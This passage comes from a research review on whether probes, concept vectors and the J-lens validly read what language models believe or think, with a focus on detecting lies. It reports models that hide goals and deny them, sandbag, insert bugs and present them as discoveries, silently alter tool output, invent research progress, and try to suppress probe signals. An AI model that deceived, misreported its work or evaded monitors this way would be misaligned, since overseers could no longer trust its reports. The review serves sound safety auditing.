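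They also built a test in which the correct answer breaks an instruction. Told to put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, the model gives either "(13)", which is correct but disobedient, or "[11]", which is wrong but obedient. The table gives the AUROC for ranking correct answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt | Correct answer disobeys |
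|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, including negated ones, in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| True statements after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict facts in the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Training on negated statements improved probes' results with characters but not with disobedience, where most of the earlier probes rated the obedient falsehood as more truthful. Von Klinski and colleagues trained their new probe on additional questions for which the prompt orders a wrong answer. The obedient answer in its training data is therefore not always the true one, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. Its results with characters are more impressive because its training data included no examples of that kind. But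 in Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the disobedience test and two similar ones, yet only 0.17 with characters, so it must be responding to something that none of the tests isolated.

Researchers also disagree about which reading would be correct. Von Klinski and colleagues count a false answer from a model playing a medieval physician as a lie because it contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat similar statements as honest. In their tests, a model speaks as a medieval farmer, makes sarcastic remarks or plays a game in which every answer must be wrong, and nobody is misled. Two earlier deception probes raised false alarms on these harmless falsehoods. It would be hard for one probe to pass both tests, because it would have to flag the physician's statements but not the farmer's. An auditor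 therefore has to decide whether to look for statements the model would normally reject or for attempts to mislead someone.

### Instructions to lie and kinds of lie

Many deception probes learn from true statements that each appear twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the wording of these instructions, the statements, the layer and the tokens. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and for 71.0% in a repeat of the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B. A probe trained with the usual instructions had an AUROC of only 0.374 on one set of lies about known facts. Training with instructions about lying under pressure raised it to 0.697.

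Averaged over ten datasets, the usual instructions scored 0.689 and the best single alternative scored 0.721. Choosing the best wording for each dataset gave 0.797, but this score is biased upward because Natarajan and colleagues chose the wordings using the test results.

Such a probe might detect the instruction and not the lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often the two agree when both instructions are equally common:

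$$\text{agreement} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\big]$$

If a model lies 10% of the time when told to be honest and 60% of the time when told to deceive, a probe that perfectly detects which instruction the model was given will be right about lying 75% of the time, assuming the two instructions are equally common. In one control, probes could still tell the instructions apart when the response contained no value the model could have lied about. A high score for distinguishing the instructions is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects lies.

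Truth probes also transfer unevenly between kinds of lie. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on five kinds of statement, including definitions, ethical judgements and facts within fiction, and each probe worked well on the other kinds. But the probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model gave up its own answer to a science question after a user who claimed to have a PhD preferred another. A probe trained on all the kinds together detected every one of them, so the model's activations did contain usable information that the probes trained on narrower data had missed.

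The direction that worked for every kind did not steer the model well. Adding it slightly worsened the model's answers, whereas adding directions specific to one kind made the model more confident in correct answers. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), which compares lies that models tell on instruction with ones they tell unprompted, also found that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it do not always go together.

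### Lies that the text cannot reveal

The best positive evidence comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). They avoided the question of intent by looking for statements that a model believes to be false. To train a probe, they collected 163,016 conversations in which earlier text settles what is true. For example, a tool returns a result and the model then misreports it. At test time, they usually added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores when the reply was "Yes" and "No".

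The probes were first tried on agents with a hidden task as well as an official one. In two collections of scenarios, the best probes detected steps that served the hidden task with AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980. The best language models that monitored only the agents' visible actions reached 0.977 and 0.976. The comparison steps included earlier ones from the same runs, when the agent had its secret instructions but hadn't yet acted on them, so the probes can't have been detecting the instructions alone.

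Only the simplest of the four probe designs, which averages linear probes from several layers, resembles a concept vector. The two most elaborate designs, one of them a small transformer, combine information from many tokens and layers. The averaged linear probes did nearly as well as these two in most of the larger models. The exception was Kimi K3, where the averaged probes had an AUROC of 0.89 and the two most elaborate designs had 0.98.

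The more important test checked whether a reading can go beyond the words in the text. It used models that the team or other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two of these models gave the same denial, which was true for one and false for the other. With the models' written reasoning removed, the probe separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.995. Word associations can't explain this result, because the denials were the same in form and content. But training a model to deny a goal could leave other traces in its activations, and the probe might respond to those.

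The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight trained models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for one trained to underperform at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this last model may not believe that it has the goal, and its AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. *Did you lie?* (2026) raises the same doubt about earlier test models, which may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. But researchers who explain a probe's failures by saying that the belief was missing need evidence about the belief that doesn't come from activations, and the effect of the example provides some.

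One of the models steers business customers towards a fictional cloud company and denies doing so, but behaves normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers at a 2% false-alarm rate, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts for free users "believes" that it has no such goal. They warn that an audit could miss a goal if it doesn't elicit the character that has that goal.

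A simpler measure detected hidden goals about as well as the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the model's own scores for "Yes" and "No" after the question about truthfulness, which gave a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight models, against 0.908 for the probe. So in these cases the probe might mainly measure how likely the model is to admit the lie. It must also measure something else, because at a 1% false-alarm rate the best probe caught more of the agents' hidden actions than this self-report did.

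### Readings in system cards

The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the model's abilities and the results of safety tests, includes a case in which an auditor gave the model invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up research progress instead. When Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to the search results, the top tokens included "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model had apparently taken the results for a prompt injection, which is text planted to manipulate a model, but its answer didn't mention this.

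The J-lens was also applied to transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model failed to find a bug in a program and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The J-lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" on the word "add", before it had written anything about deception. In another, the model silently replaced a tool's wrong output with the right value, and the J-lens showed "hiding" and "secret".

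These examples can suggest what an auditor should investigate, but researchers found them by reading J-lens output by hand, so they don't show how often such words appear in innocent transcripts. Gurnee and colleagues also caution that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might not pass through the J-space. Their test of automated auditors used eighteen claims about six transcripts and took its correct answers from the NLA study, so it partly measures whether J-lens readings agree with NLA readings.

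According to Heidari and colleagues, reports from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all describe test awareness, but some measure it from activations and others from what the model says. In one case Anthropic reported, an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model said so often that it was in a test. The evaluator didn't need to read the model's activations to decide this. A model that rarely makes such statements would be harder to assess. Probes in Heidari and colleagues' own study could separate tests from ordinary requests in models that almost never mentioned being tested, but differences in format alone might explain that result.

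## Standards proposed for validating a reading

Psychologists, like safety auditors, have no known answer to check their measurements against. They therefore check a score for anxiety or intelligence against many predictions about how that property behaves.

### Validity in psychology

In 1955, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a construct such as anxiety gets its meaning from a network of laws connecting it to other constructs and to things people can observe. For example, anxiety should rise before an exam, disturb sleep and fall with relaxation training. An anxiety questionnaire gains support if its scores follow these predictions. If the scores don't rise before an exam, the questionnaire may be poor, the theory of anxiety may be wrong, or the exam may not have worried anyone.

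Researchers face the same choice with readings. When Hollinsworth and colleagues' lie-detecting probe did badly on one model, they kept the probe and questioned whether the model had the belief. This is reasonable only if other predictions support their doubt about the model.

Campbell and Fiske's requirement that a measure be distinct from measures of other properties also matters for AI benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* used a standard statistical method to reduce scores on many benchmarks to a few underlying abilities, but the most important one seemed to be a stand-in for model size.

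Samuel Messick later argued that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, not to the test that produces it. An "aquariums" vector could be good for finding documents about aquariums but bad for finding out what a model is thinking about. Messick also distinguished two problems with scores. A score can include something irrelevant, as when a "desperate" vector responds to first-person writing. It can also leave out part of what it is meant to measure, as with the basic J-lens, which can't show concepts whose names take several tokens.

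### What researchers ask of a reading

Researchers who work with activations have proposed more specific standards:

| Proposal | Requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Klein | Name the plausible nuisances and edit each one while the concept stays fixed | Nuisances that nobody named, and whether the model uses the concept |
| Barenholtz | Compare the reading with static embeddings of the same texts | Associations that depend on context, and output planning |
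| Hollowell | Use the same procedure when comparing models, and check that the result is stable | Artefacts that the shared procedure produces in every model |
| A reviewer of the J-lens study | Use readings to suggest hypotheses and other methods to confirm them | Which other methods are good enough |

Klein considers passing the nuisance tests necessary but not sufficient for validity. Some nuisances are also hard to edit without changing the concept. A researcher can rewrite a review in the first person without changing its opinion, but can't easily remove "fish", "tank" and "glass" from a text about aquariums and keep it about aquariums.

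Barenholtz's comparison with static embeddings helps with these associated words. If a concept vector does much better than static embeddings on the same texts with the same method, fixed word associations can't explain all of its success. Equal performance is less informative, because the model may have built its concept from those associations, and the vector could then represent the concept without outperforming the embeddings.

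Hollowell gives an example of why procedures should match. Sun and colleagues had reported that no single direction of variation captured arousal in three models, with a correlation of at most 0.54. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.67 in Gemma. It fell only slightly when Hollowell skipped the step that removes neutral directions (0.62) or used Sun and colleagues' human ratings (0.64). But when Hollowell used random sets of 27 emotions, the number Sun and colleagues used, arousal moved off the second direction in about two thirds of the sets. The number of emotions could therefore explain the disagreement without any difference between the models.

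When one analysis failed its strict test, Hollowell reported no positive result from it, because the alternative ways of scoring it were introduced afterwards. Choosing the scoring in advance matters for concept vectors in general, since a researcher can otherwise try many layers, tokens and formulas until one gives the expected reading.

Matching the procedure conflicts with Campbell and Fiske's advice to use different methods. Hollowell's vectors and the original ones both came from stories by Claude Sonnet 4.5. If Claude tends to put unpaid rent into stories about desperation, both sets of vectors could partly represent unpaid rent, and researchers couldn't detect this by checking whether the two sets agree. Researchers need matched procedures to compare two models, but to validate a vector they also need stories from other writers and readings from other instruments.

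The reviewer in the table, who questioned the blackmail experiment, considers the J-lens clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses and less useful for confirming them. For example, when the lens shows the word "injection" over invented search results, it can give an auditor an idea they wouldn't get from the transcript. The auditor could then make the search results more believable and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

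A developer who commented on the review applied several of these standards in one test. The model in the test silently followed some hints, and labels showed when it had done so. On new data, a detector based on the J-lens scored 0.746 and one based on word frequencies scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the developer had set in advance, so the test didn't establish that the J-lens was better than counting words.

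### When a model represents something

All these standards concern the reading. Philosophers have also proposed conditions for saying that the model itself represents a property. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), divides a model at the activation under study. The earlier layers turn the text into the activation, and the later layers turn the activation into an output. Harding suggests three criteria:

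- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

Suppose BERT rejects the grammatical sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". Its earlier layers may have represented "waltzes" as a verb instead of a noun, and its later layers may have processed the word accordingly. If so, changing the representation from verb to noun should make BERT accept the sentence. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for different theories, not as a strict definition.

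Because a model can misrepresent a text, a reading that doesn't match the text may reflect the model's mistake rather than the researcher's. Suppose the "aquariums" reading is high for a text about a terrarium, a glass tank for land animals. If the model then says that fish live in the tank, it has probably mistaken the terrarium for an aquarium, and the reading is right about the model. If it says that lizards live there, the reading is probably wrong. An AUROC based on what the texts are about would count both cases as errors.

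Not everyone includes misrepresentation as a criterion. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses theories that explain representation as carrying information. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's version, smoke carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one, so information can't be false, though other versions are less strict. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation criterion because correct and incorrect representations explain nothing by themselves.

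*Representation in large language models* also favors a general account of representation over one tied to a particular task, like Harding's. But Harding's approach has an advantage for concept vectors. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" affected some tasks and not others, so anyone who says the model uses the "Spanish" vector has to specify the task.

### When a model believes something

Many safety audits concern a model's beliefs, such as the belief that it is being tested. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for a representation to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

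Accuracy requires the reading to be mostly right about claims that the model should know. Someone learning an unknown language similarly assumes that its speakers are usually right about whether it is raining. The standard can't be applied to claims about free will or the economy in 2050, because there are no agreed answers to compare with the reading. Among the remaining claims, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to check online. An earlier study by the same researchers added negated statements, and the accuracy of one kind of truth probe fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

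Coherence requires the reading to respect logic and to stay the same when only the wording changes. If it is a probability *p*, it should approximately satisfy

$$p(A) + p(\text{not } A) = 1, \qquad p(A \text{ and } B) \le p(A)$$

Researchers can test whether a reading is coherent without knowing whether the statement it concerns is true. But a reading of what would be true if Paris were in Spain could also be perfectly coherent, so coherence alone can't show that a reading measures belief.

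Uniformity requires the same method of reading to work across subjects, from cities to numbers. The condition is partly practical, because a reading is most useful where the researcher doesn't already know what the model believes. A model that stores truth differently for each subject might still have beliefs, but one direction couldn't reveal them all. Herrmann and Levinstein expect the condition to get easier to meet as researchers learn where to look.

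The use standard requires the representation to affect the model's output as a belief should. The expected effect is clear for grammar. If a researcher changes "people" from plural to singular inside the model, the next word should change from "are" to "is". The effect of a belief also depends on the model's goal. An honest model and a deceptive one could both benefit from true beliefs, but they would say different things. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest giving the model a clear goal, such as staying dry in the rain. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false makes it recommend a newspaper instead of an umbrella, that is evidence that the model uses the representation.

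These conditions for measuring whether a model believes something don't directly apply to measuring whether it is thinking about it. The sentence "There are no aquariums in the lobby" should lower a reading for the belief that the lobby has an aquarium, but it needn't lower a reading for thinking about aquariums, since someone can think about what isn't there. Similarly, an emotion reading should vanish when users deny the emotion if it measures what the user feels, but arguably shouldn't if it measures whether the model has the emotion in mind.

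### Whether the model has to use the concept

The proposals differ most clearly on causal evidence. Harding requires that the model use the concept, as do Herrmann and Levinstein, but Klein and Hollowell do not test whether it does.

Messick's view removes part of the disagreement, because different uses of a reading need different evidence. Someone who uses an "aquariums" vector to sort documents needs to know that the reading follows the subject of the text, and nuisance edits can provide that evidence. They don't need to know whether the model would behave differently without the vector. But the claim that the model is thinking about aquariums is about the model's processing, so evidence about the text alone isn't enough to support it.

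To validate a reading, a researcher has to show that removing or swapping the concept has a larger effect where the reading is higher. Successful steering alone isn't enough, even for claims about thinking, because the part of a vector that changes the output may contribute little to its cosine with the model's activations. Comparing high and low readings works best across texts read with the same vector, because a poor vector can produce both a low reading and a failed swap.

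The use and uniformity conditions can also conflict. Ying and colleagues found a general truth direction that worked for every kind of statement but steered the model less well than more specific directions did. The general direction is the better measure of belief if uniformity matters most, while the specific ones are better if use does. Both conditions might pick out the same representation in a model that stores truth in one place, but researchers can't assume that a model does so.

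### Available for report and in use

A model may use information without using it flexibly, and it may be ready to report information that it isn't using. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, bring this distinction from the study of human consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop global neuronal workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain does most of its processing in specialised systems, without awareness, and people become conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available for speech, reasoning and deliberate action.

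They see the J-space as a similar workspace. On their account, it contains what the model is poised to report if someone asks, whether or not it says anything. Other information can guide the output without entering the J-space. Several results described earlier illustrate the difference:

| Case | Available for report, according to the J-lens | In use for the task, according to swaps |
|---|---|---|
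| Line length, while the model continues a text | No | Not through the J-space, but the line breaks show that the model uses the length in some form |
| "Spanish", while the model continues a Spanish passage | Yes | No |
| "Spanish", when the model has to name an author | Yes | Yes |

Being represented is a weaker condition than being reported or used, as Elazar and colleagues' result for phrase beginnings in BERT showed. Dehaene and colleagues note that what people report can also differ from the information they use. For example, a visual illusion can change what people say they see without changing how they move their hands.

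In everyday speech, "thinking about" something seems to require both that the person can report it and that it occupies their reasoning at that moment, so none of these properties alone matches the phrase. A skilled typist uses the positions of the keys without thinking about them. A person reading a Spanish novel could immediately say what language it is in, but may be thinking only about the plot. A single reading is unlikely to measure both properties, so researchers would do better to say which one they tested.

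The phrase "thinking about" also suggests that a thought lasts for some time. Dehaene and colleagues proposed adapting a test from research on conditioning, in which people and animals learn to connect two events separated by a gap. In the version for language models, the first word of a sequence determines the last, and the number of words between them varies. For example, every sequence that begins with "violin" ends with "river". In preliminary results, removing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word after longer gaps, but not when the two words were adjacent. The J-space may therefore matter more for keeping information available than for making an immediate association.

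Researchers should also look at how readings vary between trials, because an average can't distinguish a faint thought from an occasional one. An average reading of 0.05 could come from 0.05 on every trial, or from 0.10 on half the trials and zero on the others. Workspace theory predicts the second pattern when the evidence for a concept is just strong enough to bring it into the workspace. Consistent with this, Gurnee and colleagues found that early layers represented both interpretations of ambiguous evidence, while the J-space in later layers quickly settled on one.

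### An agent with a deadline

Suppose an AI agent has to repair a program and write a short report. Its instructions mention a deadline of 5 p.m., and halfway through the task a tool prints the time as 16:50. The reading on a "deadline" vector rises. The agent then chooses a five-minute set of tests instead of a more thorough one that takes forty minutes.

The reading may have risen because the agent is taking the deadline into account, but the rise could also come from the word in its instructions, a plan to mention the deadline in the report, or an artefact. For example, if the stories used to make the vector were mostly urgent in tone, the vector may partly measure urgency. The following changes would help distinguish these explanations. Each cell gives the expected change in the reading, except in the last row, which gives the effect on behaviour.

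| Change | The agent uses the deadline | Lexical priming | Output planning | Urgent tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the deadline to another team, using the same words | Falls | Little change | Falls if the agent no longer plans to mention it | Little change |
| Remove all deadline words, say that the computer shuts down at 17:00, and change the clock from 09:10 to 16:50 | Rises | Little change | Rises only if the agent plans to use the word | Little change |
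| Make the messages calmer but keep the deadline | Little change | Little change | Little change | Falls |
| Replace the report with a choice between test sets A and B | Stays high | Stays high | Falls | Little change |
| Announce that the deadline no longer applies | Falls | Stays high or rises | Falls unless the agent plans to mention the change | Little change |
| Swap the representation of "little time" for "plenty of time" | The agent chooses the longer tests | No specific effect on the choice | The report changes, but not the choice | No specific effect on the choice |

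Exchanging the two teams' circumstances keeps the average of the static embeddings the same, so that average can't explain a change in the reading. The shutdown test instead removes the deadline words, so the model has to work out the time remaining. Neither test separates use from planning, so the table also includes a task without a report and a swap that affects the agent's choice.

The comparison also needs the controls from *Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs*, which repeated the copying experiment in 14 open-weight models. The controls include prompts that only mention the concept and vectors for unrelated concepts. A researcher could also give the agent an identical transcript up to the point of measurement. Otherwise, a hurried agent might write different text, and the reading could reflect that text. For the swap, random vectors of the same size would show whether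 the agent changes its choice merely because its activations have changed.

An auditor would also want to know whether the agent could rush its work while keeping the "deadline" reading low. The same researchers tested a similar question with deception probes in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. They told the models to give wrong answers to some questions and to suppress the signal the probes detect. The probes' performance did not clearly fall, and the models still chose to give wrong answers in 88% to 96% of the relevant trials. A similar instruction could test the "deadline" reading, though the results from these two models may not hold for a more capable one.

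Suppose the experiment gives these invented readings:

| | The agent has no deadline | The agent has a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| "Deadline" is absent from the text | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| "Deadline" is in the text | 0.07 | 0.12 |

The highest reading consists of

$$0.12 = \underbrace{0.02}_{\text{baseline}} + \underbrace{0.05}_{\text{word}} + \underbrace{0.02}_{\text{deadline}} + \underbrace{0.03}_{\text{both together}}$$

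Half of the 0.10 rise occurs when the word appears but the agent has no deadline, and another 0.02 occurs when the agent has a deadline but the word is absent. The remaining 0.03 occurs only when both are present, perhaps because the model attends more to the word when the deadline applies to its own work.

If the swap also made the agent choose the longer tests, and random vectors didn't, the auditor would have good evidence that the agent's choice depended on how much time it thought it had. But the size of the reading would still be a poor measure of how much the deadline mattered to the agent, since mentioning another team's deadline raises the reading more than giving the agent its own deadline without using the word "deadline".
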